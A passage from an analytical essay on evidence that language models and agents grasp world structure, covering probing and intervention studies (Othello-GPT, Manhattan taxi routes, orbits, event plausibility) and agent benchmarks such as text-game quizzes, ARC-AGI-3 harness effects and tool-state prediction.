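The requirement may be too strict, however, since people often fail it. Chacón Sartori cites a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found that people explained their choices with plausible reasons that had not influenced them. He also discusses master craftsmen who act well from experience but can't say why, and who therefore lack genuine understanding under his criteria. For functional understanding, it seems enough that the same information about the structure shapes both what the agent says and what it does. A tester can look for this by changing CASCADE to RESTRICT and checking whether the explanation and the action both change. Two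 separate mechanisms could still produce the same result, and behaviour might not reveal this until their outputs conflicted.

### What one right answer is worth

We can use the potemkin study to estimate roughly how strongly a correct definition indicates understanding. Suppose a model understands half of the concepts and defines all of those correctly. To define 94.2 percent of concepts correctly overall, it must also correctly define about 88 percent of the concepts it doesn't understand. A correct definition would then raise the probability that it understands a given concept from 50 percent to only 53 percent ($0.5/0.942 \approx 0.53$). A wrong definition would be much more informative, because on these assumptions the model only gets definitions wrong for concepts it doesn't understand.

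Chacón Sartori's figures allow a similar estimate for actions. If 72 percent of the compiler actions succeeded and only 41 percent of the explanations were grounded, then at least 31 percent of the rounds, or 43 percent of the successes, combined a successful action with an ungrounded explanation. In the tuning experiment, at least a third of the grounded explanations accompanied failed actions. These figures are subject to the weaknesses of the experiments, but they suggest that a successful action is not enough to show that the explanation is grounded, or the reverse.

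A right answer is stronger evidence of understanding when the agent would have struggled to produce it without understanding. A correct definition of a foreign key is weak evidence, because an agent can repeat one from memory. A correct prediction of how many invoices a deletion would remove is much stronger. The same is true of actions. An agent may leave the invoices alone out of caution, but caution would not enable it to repair a bad deletion without losing newer orders. Asking the agent questions afterwards, as Liu and colleagues do in their text games, can show whether it also knows the parts of the structure that the task didn't require.

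## Evidence from inside models

An agent's behaviour may not show whether the same grasp of a schema shapes both what it says and what it does. Researchers can then examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its next token. They can record all of them, change some, and see how this affects the output. They have done this most thoroughly with small networks trained on a board game, a street map or a set of orbits, where they know the true structure and can check their findings against it.

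### Probes and interventions

A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, or vector, $x$. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property of the environment from $x$. They run the model on many inputs for which they know the right answer, train the probe on most of the resulting vectors and test it on the rest. A linear probe computes

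$$\mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

where $W$ is a table of learned weights and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer of its own, so it can do more computation on what it receives.

To test whether a model has registered that the invoices will survive a deletion, researchers could show it thousands of generated schemas and train a probe on its activations to predict what happens to the invoices. High accuracy would mean that the activations contain enough information to work out the answer. But the probe may have computed part of the answer itself, and the model may never use the information. For example, if a schema contains the word RESTRICT, the activations will carry a trace of that word, and the probe may have learned only to detect it.

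To reduce these worries, researchers can train the same probe on a network with random weights and see how much of the input it can recover when the network has learned nothing. They can also probe for a property that never appears in the input and takes some work to derive. Neither precaution shows that the model uses the information. Testing that requires an intervention, in which researchers change $x$ until it represents a different state of the environment, let the model finish its computation, and check whether the output fits the new state. In the example, they would push the activations from "invoices stay" towards "invoices go". If the model uses this information, it should then predict a different number of lost rows and answer unrelated questions as before.

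### A board that nobody described

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one the player already has on the board. The trapped discs then change colour. A transcript of a game lists only the squares the players chose, so a reader has to work out the discs' colours from the moves to know which moves are legal.

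Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT to continue transcripts of Othello games. They didn't give it the rules or tell it that the squares form a grid. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To test whether it had memorised games, they trained another copy without the games that began with one particular opening move, which make up a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02 percent.

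They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 percent of squares wrong, but the best nonlinear probe got only 1.7 percent wrong. On a network with random weights, nonlinear probes got about 25 percent wrong, so most of the information about colours came from training.

To test whether the model used this internal board, the researchers picked one square and adjusted the activations until the probe read a different disc there. They compared the model's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves it chose and legal moves it missed as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model is unlikely to have relied on memories of similar games for these boards,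 because its training data contained none of them.

The failure of the linear probes turned out to depend on what the researchers had asked them to find. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to read each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes were up to 99.6 percent accurate, while linear probes for black and white reached about 75 percent. The researchers could then edit the board with a single addition,

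$$x' = x + \alpha\, d,$$

where $d$ is the direction the probe uses for "mine", "yours" or "empty" and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. Errors after changing a disc's colour fell from 2.72 to 0.10. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks some information. A model might have no readable record of each foreign key's type but a clear one of which rows would block the deletion.

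The internal board is also only part of how Othello-GPT works. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often found the correct legal moves before the layer where their probes could first read the whole board correctly. Simpler rules may be enough to find legal moves when few squares are empty. Editing the internal board still changed the model's moves late in the game, so the model seems to use both methods in parallel.

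Later work has examined whether these findings extend beyond one small network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) applied new probing methods to several language models, some of them already pretrained on ordinary text. Other researchers have studied how coherent the models' knowledge is, and their results are less encouraging.

### A map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained models on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each journey started with an origin and a destination, followed by a list of compass directions. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from the shortest routes between real pickup and drop-off points, and another from random walks through the streets. (A third learned from slightly varied shortest routes and scored much like the first.)

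By the usual measures, the models had learned the city. Nearly every next turn they chose was legal, and 97 percent of the routes from the shortest-route model were the shortest possible. A linear probe also identified the taxi's current intersection from the activations more than 90 percent of the time.

Legal next moves are weak evidence, however. The researchers show this with a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet it will almost always make a legal move because the columns are rarely full. A tester may have to look many moves ahead to tell two boards apart.

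Vafa and colleagues therefore compared whole continuations. Let $q(s)$ be the true state after a sequence $s$, here the taxi's intersection and its destination. Let $L(s)$ be the set of continuations the model accepts after $s$, meaning those in which it gives every step a probability above 1 percent. A model that has recovered the map should pass two tests:

$$q(s_1) = q(s_2) \Rightarrow L(s_1) = L(s_2), \qquad q(s_1) \neq q(s_2) \Rightarrow L(s_1) \neq L(s_2)$$

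The first test, compression, checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same corner with the same destination ahead. The second, distinction, checks whether the model can identify continuations that are legal after one route but illegal after another when the two routes lead to different states. Distinction has two scores. Precision is the share of the differences identified by the model that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences that the model identifies.

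| Measure | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reads the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes with 1% random detours | 69% | 99% |

Some of the low scores look worse than they are. The shortest-route model gives little probability to legal turns that make a journey longer, and the test counts these turns as rejected, so the model's poor recall may partly reflect the goal it learned. This explains the low compression score less well, because the shortest way on from a corner doesn't depend on how the taxi got there. But compression is a strict test. The model gets no credit for a pair of routes if it accepts even one continuation after one route but not after the other, and a small change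 in probability around the 1 percent cutoff can cause this.

The researchers' reconstructed map is easier to interpret. They took thousands of routes from the random-walk model, which had the best scores, and had a program fit streets to them, using real streets wherever it could. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. A map drawn the same way from genuine routes, with random mistakes added at the model's own error rate, was much closer to Manhattan's real streets. The model's errors were rare, but they didn't look like random departures from a correct map.

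In the detour experiment, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, and the model had to continue from there. When each turn had a 1 percent chance of being replaced, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 percent. Neuroscience News' *Can Language Models Really Understand?* quotes Vafa describing this as closing 1 percent of the streets, but the experiment changed individual turns. The training journeys averaged about 38 turns, and only about 32 percent of journeys of that length would include a detour ($1 - 0.99^{38} \approx 0.32$). If the test journeys were similar in length, the model failed on most of those with at least one detour.

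The random-walk model still completed 74 percent of its routes when the chance of a detour was 75 percent at each turn. Its training had included many inefficient routes, whereas the shortest-route model had hardly seen a taxi leave the best route and recover. The same contrast appeared in Othello, where a model trained on championship games did badly on the compression, distinction and detour tests, while one trained on random games did well on all of them. Nanda and colleagues had edited the board inside the random-games model, so the model with a readable board also played fairly coherently. An agent trained mostly on successful runs could have the shortest-route model's weakness. It might handle a familiar migration well but lose track of the schema after one unexpected error.

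Vafa and colleagues also gave compression and distinction tests to general-purpose language models, using puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and not the other, and its compression score was 0.21. The result is too old to be a good measure of what models can do now, but it shows that a model can score perfectly on a task and still judge the same state inconsistently.

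### Orbits without gravity

Kepler showed that planets move in ellipses, and Newton found a law that explains those orbits as well as cannonballs and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a star and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position.

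They then trained the network further on a small number of examples of a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. The idea was that the way a network extends a few examples to new cases reveals what it has already learned. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should find this task easy, since force follows from the masses and the distance between them:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

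The network predicted the forces poorly. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time. They concluded that the network behaved as if it had separate rules of thumb for each sample.

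The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the network. When a star is much heavier than its planets, a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the positions contain little information about it. The force on the planet can't be calculated without that mass, which the comparison model received directly. The missing information might explain some of the strange formulas, but not a failure to learn how acceleration depends on distance. A fairer test would have the network predict acceleration instead of force.

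The study doesn't show that networks can't learn such laws. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says the team asked whether models have made this leap so far, not whether they can. Vafa and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a network recovered the law of gravitation after its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates why the ordinary transformer failed, focusing on the assumptions built into such networks.

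### How a readable state and an incoherent map can both be real

The taxi results can seem contradictory, since a probe found the right intersection over 90 percent of the time in models whose maps made no sense. A simplified picture shows that there need be no contradiction. Suppose that the activations after a route are the sum of two parts,

$$x = \ell + h,$$

where $\ell$ marks the current intersection and $h$ is left over from the route the taxi took. Researchers train a probe $W$ to find the intersection, so it learns to ignore the leftovers, which means that $Wh$ is close to zero. The model's later layers do a different calculation, $Ux$, to choose the next turn. Nothing guarantees that $Uh$ is also close to zero. The probe can therefore give the same correct answer for two routes to the same corner while the model goes on to treat them differently.

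Finding the taxi's location with a probe also doesn't show that the model has a map, because a map consists of the links between locations. A model may encode where the taxi is without encoding every street that leads out of there. In van Duijn and colleagues' terms, a probe can establish a world model only in the weak sense, meaning that the state can be decoded.

The 2025 study adds another explanation, based on Othello models trained further to output the full board. Their boards often contained mistakes, but the legal moves on the mistaken board were frequently exactly the same as those on the real one. The models had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move. Next-token training rewards a distinction only if it helps to predict some later token, and the distinctions that matter immediately are the easiest to learn. For example, two database schemas may accept the same next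 ten commands and differ only when someone deletes a customer.

This result can be consistent with the nearly perfect probes of the earlier Othello work, because the two methods measure different things. A probe tests whether a board can be read from fixed activations and ignores everything else in them. Further training on a few examples shows which information a network relies on when it learns something new. In the second kind of test, the researchers gave random labels to boards and checked whether a network extended them consistently to other games that reached the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, an Othello-trained transformer scored 0.70, and one with no Othello training scored 0.71. A network can thus contain a readable board, and even use it to choose moves, without relying on it when it learns a new task.

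### Features and rules in larger models

Large language models have no single board or map to look for, so researchers often start by asking what the model represents. Beckmann and Queloz explain that this is difficult mainly because a model seems to store far more features than a layer has neurons. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to some entity or property. These directions overlap, and one neuron may contribute to hundreds of them. To separate them, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few items from a very large set, and researchers work out what each item stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most.

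In 2024, Templeton and colleagues used this method on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to images of the bridge and to descriptions of it in different languages, and responded most strongly only when the bridge was present. They then steered the model by holding the feature at ten times its normal maximum while the model wrote. The model brought every conversation back to the bridge. When a user asked about the model's physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

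Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the feature is a working part of the model and not a mere correlate. The feature clearly affects the output, but they also cite a stricter standard, on which a feature represents something only if the model uses it in a way that explains the model's success. Exaggerating a feature until the model talks nonsense doesn't directly show that. The Othello edits were more informative because the researchers could predict which moves should become legal, and the model chose them. A comparable test for the bridge might replace it with another bridge inside the model and check that answers about location, colour and length all change to match.

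Researchers have also become more cautious about sparse autoencoders since then. Beckmann and Queloz report that some of the features these autoencoders find either fail to generalise to new data or reflect statistical artefacts, and that a single feature can split into several. Researchers have proposed fixes but still disagree about how reliable the method is.

The clearest evidence that training can also produce general rules comes from grokking, a phenomenon reported in 2022. A network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then quite suddenly begins to get new examples right as well. Later work found that networks usually become simpler inside when this happens, as if a compact procedure had replaced the memorised cases.

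Adding hours on a twelve-hour clock shows why it matters whether a network has memorised answers or learned a rule. A network that has memorised the answers for 100 of the 144 possible pairs of hours has no basis for answering the other 44, whereas one that has learned the rule can answer all 144.

Grokking happens only during training, so an agent can't grok a company's schema between its first query and its fortieth. Finding a sound rule inside a large model doesn't show that the rule determines a particular answer, because cruder mechanisms can override it.

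### Unlikely, impossible and nonsensical events

More recent work has looked in ordinary language models for something closer to knowledge of how the world works. In *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026), Lepori, Hu and colleagues looked for internal signals that distinguish common, unusual, impossible and nonsensical events. For example, chilling a drink with ice is common, with snow unusual, with fire impossible, and with yesterday nonsensical.

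They took pairs of sentences that differed only in category, such as a common and an impossible version of the same event, and recorded the activations at the final full stop. Subtracting one vector from the other and averaging over $N$ pairs gave a direction for the difference:

$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_{+}^{(i)} - r_{-}^{(i)}\right)$$

Each new pair was classified by which sentence's activations lay further along $\bar{v}$. The directions were found in one set of sentences and tested on three others, which included different kinds of impossibility. Some test pairs were designed to mislead, for example by using the same words in a different order ("The laptop bought the teacher").

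The models tested were open models from the GPT-2, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. In those with at least two billion parameters (adjustable weights), the internal directions distinguished kinds of events at least as well as the probability the model assigned to each sentence, and sometimes much better. The distinction between unlikely and impossible events was the hardest and the last to appear during training. Neuroscience News' *How AI “Brain States” Decode Reality*, based on material from Brown University, reports 85 percent accuracy on these pairs, well above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

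Output probabilities don't reliably reflect the same distinction. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found conditions in which every model they tested did worse than chance. The models gave a higher probability to a car receiving a parking ticket from "the brake" than to a merely unlikely alternative. Related words raise a sentence's probability even when the event makes no sense. Lepori and colleagues therefore seem to have found information that is present in the models but doesn't reliably determine the probabilities they assign to words.

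The internal signals also matched people's judgements, including their doubts. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to predict how many people would call an event possible from either the internal directions or the sentence probabilities. Some of the results for Gemma-2-9B follow.

| Someone is about to... | People who said "possible" | Prediction from internal directions | Prediction from sentence probability |
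|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

In Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), Lepori describes the work as some evidence that models have encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world". The evidence perhaps supports a little less than even this cautious claim. A direction may separate impossible events from unlikely ones without encoding why the impossible ones are impossible. The direction for this distinction also correlated with how easy a sentence was to imagine, whether it made sense and how grammatical it was, which the researchers say makes it hard to interpret. They used their directions to steer the models' writing, but they call this causal evidence preliminary.

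General knowledge can't settle what is possible in a particular database, because that depends on the schema. Researchers could adapt the method by showing a model the same sentence, "The command deleted the customer and the invoices", once after the CASCADE version of the schema and once after the RESTRICT version. If the signal for impossibility appeared only after the RESTRICT version, even with new table names, that would be evidence that the model had applied the rule to the schema it was given.

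### From a single prompt to an agent in mid-task

These experiments show that next-token training can produce an internal state that a network uses to choose its moves, as it did in Othello, but can also produce excellent predictions without a coherent map. They do not show how often either happens in current agents, and there are several obstacles to finding out by the same methods.

Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games on the same board, so its weights could specialize in that board. An agent typically has to combine what it learned about foreign keys in training with a schema it first reads during the task. A toy network's performance on one structure, after long training, is weak evidence of how well a large model does this. The toy network could do worse because it is small and was trained on nothing else, or better because it was trained on that structure so extensively.

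An agent can also keep information outside its activations. Othello-GPT has to reconstruct the board from a list of moves alone, whereas an agent can query the database again or read in its log that it deleted customer 4471 ten steps earlier. If a probe finds no sign of that deletion in the activations at step 40, the agent may have lost track of it or may not have looked it up yet. Researchers would need to read the activations just before the agent writes a command that depends on the deletion.

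The log also complicates interventions. Nanda and colleagues had to edit several layers of Othello-GPT to change its moves, possibly because later layers could still draw on what earlier ones had computed. An agent rereads its log at every step. If researchers changed its internal state from CASCADE to RESTRICT once, the schema in the log would still contain CASCADE, and the agent might well return to its original state on the next step. That would be correct, since the log is accurate, but an experimenter could mistake it for evidence that the internal state had no effect.

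Researchers could still run a suitable experiment on databases, because a program can compute the true state after every command. They could run an agent on generated schemas, train a probe to predict the database's state from the model's activations just before each deletion, and test the probe on schemas with new names and new combinations of keys. They could then edit the state represented in the activations and check whether the agent's next command changes as it should. This would require access to the activations, which providers of commercial models usually don't give their customers.

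Compression and detours can be tested without such access. A company can create the invoices key with CASCADE in one copy of its database, and in another copy create it with RESTRICT and later change it to CASCADE. The two databases end up the same, so an agent that has followed either history should predict the same result for a deletion. The company can also undo one of the agent's changes halfway through its work, or make a legitimate change of its own, and check whether the agent's later predictions account for this.

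## Trials of agents in unfamiliar environments

Researchers have put agents into new text games, puzzles without instructions and simulated households to see what they learn by acting there.

### Tasks first, then a quiz

Liu and colleagues generated 30 text-game worlds to compare what agents can do in a world with what they know about it. The smallest worlds have three to five rooms, and the largest have 16 to 20 rooms and about 30 objects. The agent carries out a set of tasks in a world, such as recovering a key from the canteen floor, and then answers a quiz about the same world. There are 224 tasks and 1,967 questions in all.

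An agent that only ever went to the kitchen would have no chance to learn about the rest of the house, so the tasks have to lead it around. A program lists every room and object the player can reach, writes a candidate task for each, and works out which rooms and objects the solution involves. It then repeatedly picks the task $s$ with the largest gain,

$$\mathrm{Gain}(s) = \sum_{x \,\in\, \mathrm{Cover}(s)\, \cap\, U} w_x,$$

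where $\mathrm{Cover}(s)$ is what the solution involves, $U$ is everything that no chosen task covers yet, and $w_x$ is a weight. Objects and interactions weigh more than rooms. The program stops when $U$ is empty.

The quiz covers where things are, which rooms connect, what direction one room is from another, which key fits which lock, and the hidden states of objects. A program generates the questions from the world's list of facts and marks the answers. It also checks the agent's log, and if the agent never took the actions needed to learn a fact, the correct answer to a question about that fact becomes "non-answerable".

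Suppose a game world contains a locked chest, and the quiz asks whether the chest is locked at the start. A player can find out only by trying to open it. Three agents might fare as follows.

| What the agent did | Correct answer | Agent's answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to open the chest | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Saw the chest and walked past | Non-answerable | Yes | 0 |
| Never found the room | Non-answerable | Non-answerable | 1 |

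The second agent loses the mark even though the chest is locked, which is reasonable because it was guessing. The third agent gets the same mark as the first but knows nothing about the chest.

### Credit for not knowing

GPT-5.1 completed 68.75 percent of the tasks and scored 50.23 percent on the quiz. Qwen3-32B completed only 34.38 percent of the tasks but scored higher on the quiz, at 58.55 percent. Liu and colleagues take differences like this as evidence that task success is a poor guide to what an agent knows.

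The marking rule could also explain this result. An agent that explores less faces more questions whose correct answer is "non-answerable". An agent that never left the first room and gave that answer every time would score close to 100 percent.

The results by question type suggest that this affected the scores. Qwen3-32B with an added memory system called A-MEM had the highest quiz score in the study, 60.29 percent, but completed only 18.30 percent of the tasks. The published percentages imply the following numbers of correct answers.

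| Question type | Questions | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-32B with A-MEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 611 | 382 | 373 |
| Connection | 422 | 218 | 301 |
| Direction | 405 | 185 | 270 |
| Key and lock | 170 | 74 | 75 |
| Hidden state | 359 | 129 | 167 |
| Total | 1,967 | 988 | 1,186 |

Qwen's lead is 198 questions, 168 of them about connections and directions. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues report that models could often get these two types right by answering "non-answerable", because they hadn't visited the relevant rooms. Qwen was slightly behind on questions about locations, which an agent usually sees for itself.

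This doesn't prove that Qwen knew less. An agent can fail a task because it wandered, and it may see many rooms while wandering. Settling this would require knowing how many questions were answerable for each agent and how many of those it got right. The same doubt applies to the study's other finding that quiz scores stayed fairly stable as the worlds grew while task success fell. In a large world an agent probably sees a smaller share of the rooms, so more of its marks could come from saying it doesn't know.

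Admitting ignorance deserves some credit, but trials should score it separately. An agent that knows it hasn't seen the cellar is safer than one that makes up details about it, but neither could find its way around the cellar.

### What agents leave untried, and what they lose

Agents did worst on hidden states, scoring between 27 and 47 percent, compared with 55 to 68 percent on locations. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents' main limitation is a lack of exploration. Developers usually train agents to finish a task in few steps, which discourages exploratory actions such as trying the lid of a chest unrelated to the task.

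That plausibly explains why agents miss things, but it can't fully explain the low scores. Under the marking rule, an agent doesn't lose marks for something it had no chance to observe, as long as it says so. An agent that lost marks on an untested chest must therefore have claimed to know whether the chest was locked. The results on hidden states in the appendix are poor whether or not the agent had the evidence, so agents seem to have misremembered some states and made up others.

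A tester could separate exploring from remembering by giving the same model the same quiz with a complete log of someone else's tour, in which every door and container has been tried. If the model does much better with this log than with its own, its exploration was at fault. If it does about as well, the problem is how it uses the evidence. This version would also remove the "non-answerable" problem, because the log would contain an answer to every question.

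The study's results on memory are easier to interpret. The simplest agents kept the full history of their actions in the prompt. Others used one of three memory systems, which store selected or summarised information and retrieve it later. All three systems lowered task success for all three models tested with them. For GLM-4.6, success fell from 61 percent with the full history to between 39 and 51 percent. Its score on matching keys to locks fell from 38 to 25 percent with one of the systems, Mem0. Liu and colleagues suggest that summaries drop small details that matter later. For example, a note that the player "found three keys" is accurate but doesn't help the agent work out which key opens a particular door.

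### Games without instructions

Unlike the text games, ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives the agent no instructions. Buntz (2026) writes in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that the agent has to explore an unfamiliar game, infer its rules and goal, and plan effective actions. The foundation designed the games so that people can solve all of them.

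Models improved quickly on this benchmark. The best frontier model scored 0.50 percent at the March 2026 release, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper introducing ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with another, the provider adapter. The model also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

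The action count makes this better evidence of understanding than an ordinary success rate. An agent that pressed buttons at random might eventually finish a level, but it would use far more actions than a person who had worked out the rule. ARC Prize also reports that Astra turned the games into compact symbolic world models, writing the mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. A tester can compare such rules with the game's code and check whether the agent's moves follow them. Changing a rule halfway through a game would be a further test. If a wall began to let the agent through, for example, an agent that had learned the mechanics should notice within a few moves and keep the rules that still hold.

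### Model or harness

The two scores for Astra come from the same model on the same day. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The provider adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. The run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the standard harness.

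OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the harness retained its reasoning and compacted the conversation.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. If that setting does stop the model from reasoning at length, the adapter had little hidden reasoning to preserve, and most of the gain would have come from a fuller record of the game. That fits the finding in the text games that agents did better with their whole history than with summaries of it. TNW also warns against comparing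 Astra's 99.9 percent with the widely quoted 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol got that score in the standard harness.

The ability to discover a game's rules seems to belong to the model. As described, the adapter contains no rules of any game. It controls what the model sees of its own past, and the model still has to work out that, say, touching a blue square opens a gate. But the model builds up its understanding of a particular game over many moves, and between moves that understanding exists only in what the harness has kept. A person who forgot every afternoon what they had learned in the morning would be just as intelligent, but we wouldn't say they understood the game they had been playing all day. Understanding of a particular game therefore seems to belong to the model and harness together.

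Some harnesses contribute more than memory. If a programmer adds a search procedure that tries out moves, or a module that picks out the objects on the screen, the programmer has already done part of the work of understanding, much as in Block's lookup table. Strands Agents, an agent software vendor, claims a score of 99.95 percent for Claude Opus 5 with the vendor's own harness. That score is comparable with the model's official 30.16 percent only if both runs used the same hidden games. Even then, we would want to know what the harness did before crediting the model.

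A tester can give one agent's notes on a game to a different model and see whether that model plays well from the first move. If it does, the notes contain the rules. The tester can also run the original model in the same harness on a new kind of game and see whether the advantage remains.

### Predicting what the environment will do

None of these trials requires the agent to predict what an action will do. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested such predictions in five text environments. A model reads the history and the next action, then writes the environment's response, which must match the real one exactly.

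| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Small model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text games) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

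The small model in the last column is Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers trained on 40,000 to 160,000 recorded examples per environment. Exact matching understates accuracy in the last three rows, because different wordings can describe the same outcome. The trained model scored 79 percent on the software tools by a measure of shared words.

Small errors could still add up over a long task. To check, the researchers had agents carry out whole tasks in an environment simulated by the trained model, then replayed the same actions in the real one. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agents' success rate when they worked directly in the real environment. Averaged over seven agents, the ratio was between 0.91 and 0.96 in the first three environments but only 0.67 in the online shop. No model can deduce from a search query which products a shop stocks. When the researchers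 started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

The trained model also did worse with agents unlike the one it had learned from. Its examples came from GPT-4o, and the ratio often fell below 0.7 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which made moves that GPT-4o wouldn't. In the science environment, training on examples from four different agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81. The Manhattan models had the same weakness when a detour took them off the shortest route. New rooms affected the trained model much less. In household layouts and room types absent from the training data, success rates inside the model stayed close to the real ones, which suggests that it had learned how the objects behave and not just where they were.

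A usable prediction can prevent irreversible mistakes. In the shopping environment, buying something ends the task. The researchers had agents simulate each purchase first and go ahead only if the model predicted success. All seven agents did better with this check, though several improved by only a point or two.

### The message and the data behind it

These experiments graded only predictions of the text that the environment sends back, which may show little of what has changed. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could predict both the message a tool would return and every change to the data. The test used 400 tool calls from 167 simulated software systems, such as a fund manager's records or a login service. The model was given the tool's source code and the complete data from before the call.

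When a call changed nothing, the seven models predicted that almost perfectly. When it changed something, they predicted the complete set of changes correctly only 10 to 23 percent of the time. That rate was 36 to 72 percent for calls that made a single change, and no model got above 4 percent on calls that made five. Letting the models reason before answering hardly helped, as they were still right on only 19 to 25 percent of all the calls that changed something.

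The overall scores make the models look better than this. Qwen3.5, the best of them, predicted the data correctly in 42.3 percent of all cases. But a quarter of the calls changed nothing, so always predicting "no change" would score 25 percent.

Messages were much easier to predict than data. GLM-5 got 80.5 percent of the messages right but only 41 percent of the data. On calls that made three or more changes, four of the models each predicted the message perfectly in at least half of their failures. An agent could predict that a deletion will return "success" but miss the invoices that are deleted with it.

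Some of the failures involve values that no model could work out from the code, such as the exact time at which a tool ran. GPT-5.4 failed on 202 of the 250 calls with at least three changes, and 28 percent of those failures involved a value of this kind. Even without those failures, it got only 48 of about 193 calls right, or about a quarter.

The number of changes also matters less than their variety. One call blocked ten consecutive dates in a property's calendar, and most of the models got all ten changes right because they only had to repeat one pattern. Every model failed on a call that verified a one-time password, which made five changes in three different places, each for its own reason. This fits Wilkenfeld's link between understanding and compression, since the models did well when one rule covered every change and badly when they had to trace several consequences through the code.

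### Beliefs that the evidence doesn't shift

In one call, the tool had to mark a task as completed, and the data in the prompt listed the task as "in progress". DeepSeek-V3.2 nevertheless predicted an error message stating that the task was already complete. Gemini-3.1-Pro predicted that another task had to be finished first, and MiniMax-M2.7 that the task didn't exist. In another case, three models predicted that the tool would reject valid wildlife sightings because of latitudes such as 38.75, although the code contained no such check.

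Liu, Hui and colleagues suggest that the models' general knowledge of how such software usually works overrode the facts they had been given. Task managers often block attempts to complete a task twice. Such an expectation is useful when an agent has no better information, but here the prompt contained the answer.

A related failure can occur when the world changes during a task. Suppose an agent in a text game sees a key on the kitchen table, and the tester then moves the key to the cellar. Until the agent has some sign of the move, it should still say that the key is in the kitchen. Once it returns and finds the table empty, it should stop saying so and look elsewhere. The tester needs to check both cases, because an agent that doubts everything it saw earlier could pass the second alone. If the agent goes wrong only after seeing the empty table, it remembers what it saw but fails to revise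 its beliefs correctly.

### When the structure includes what others know

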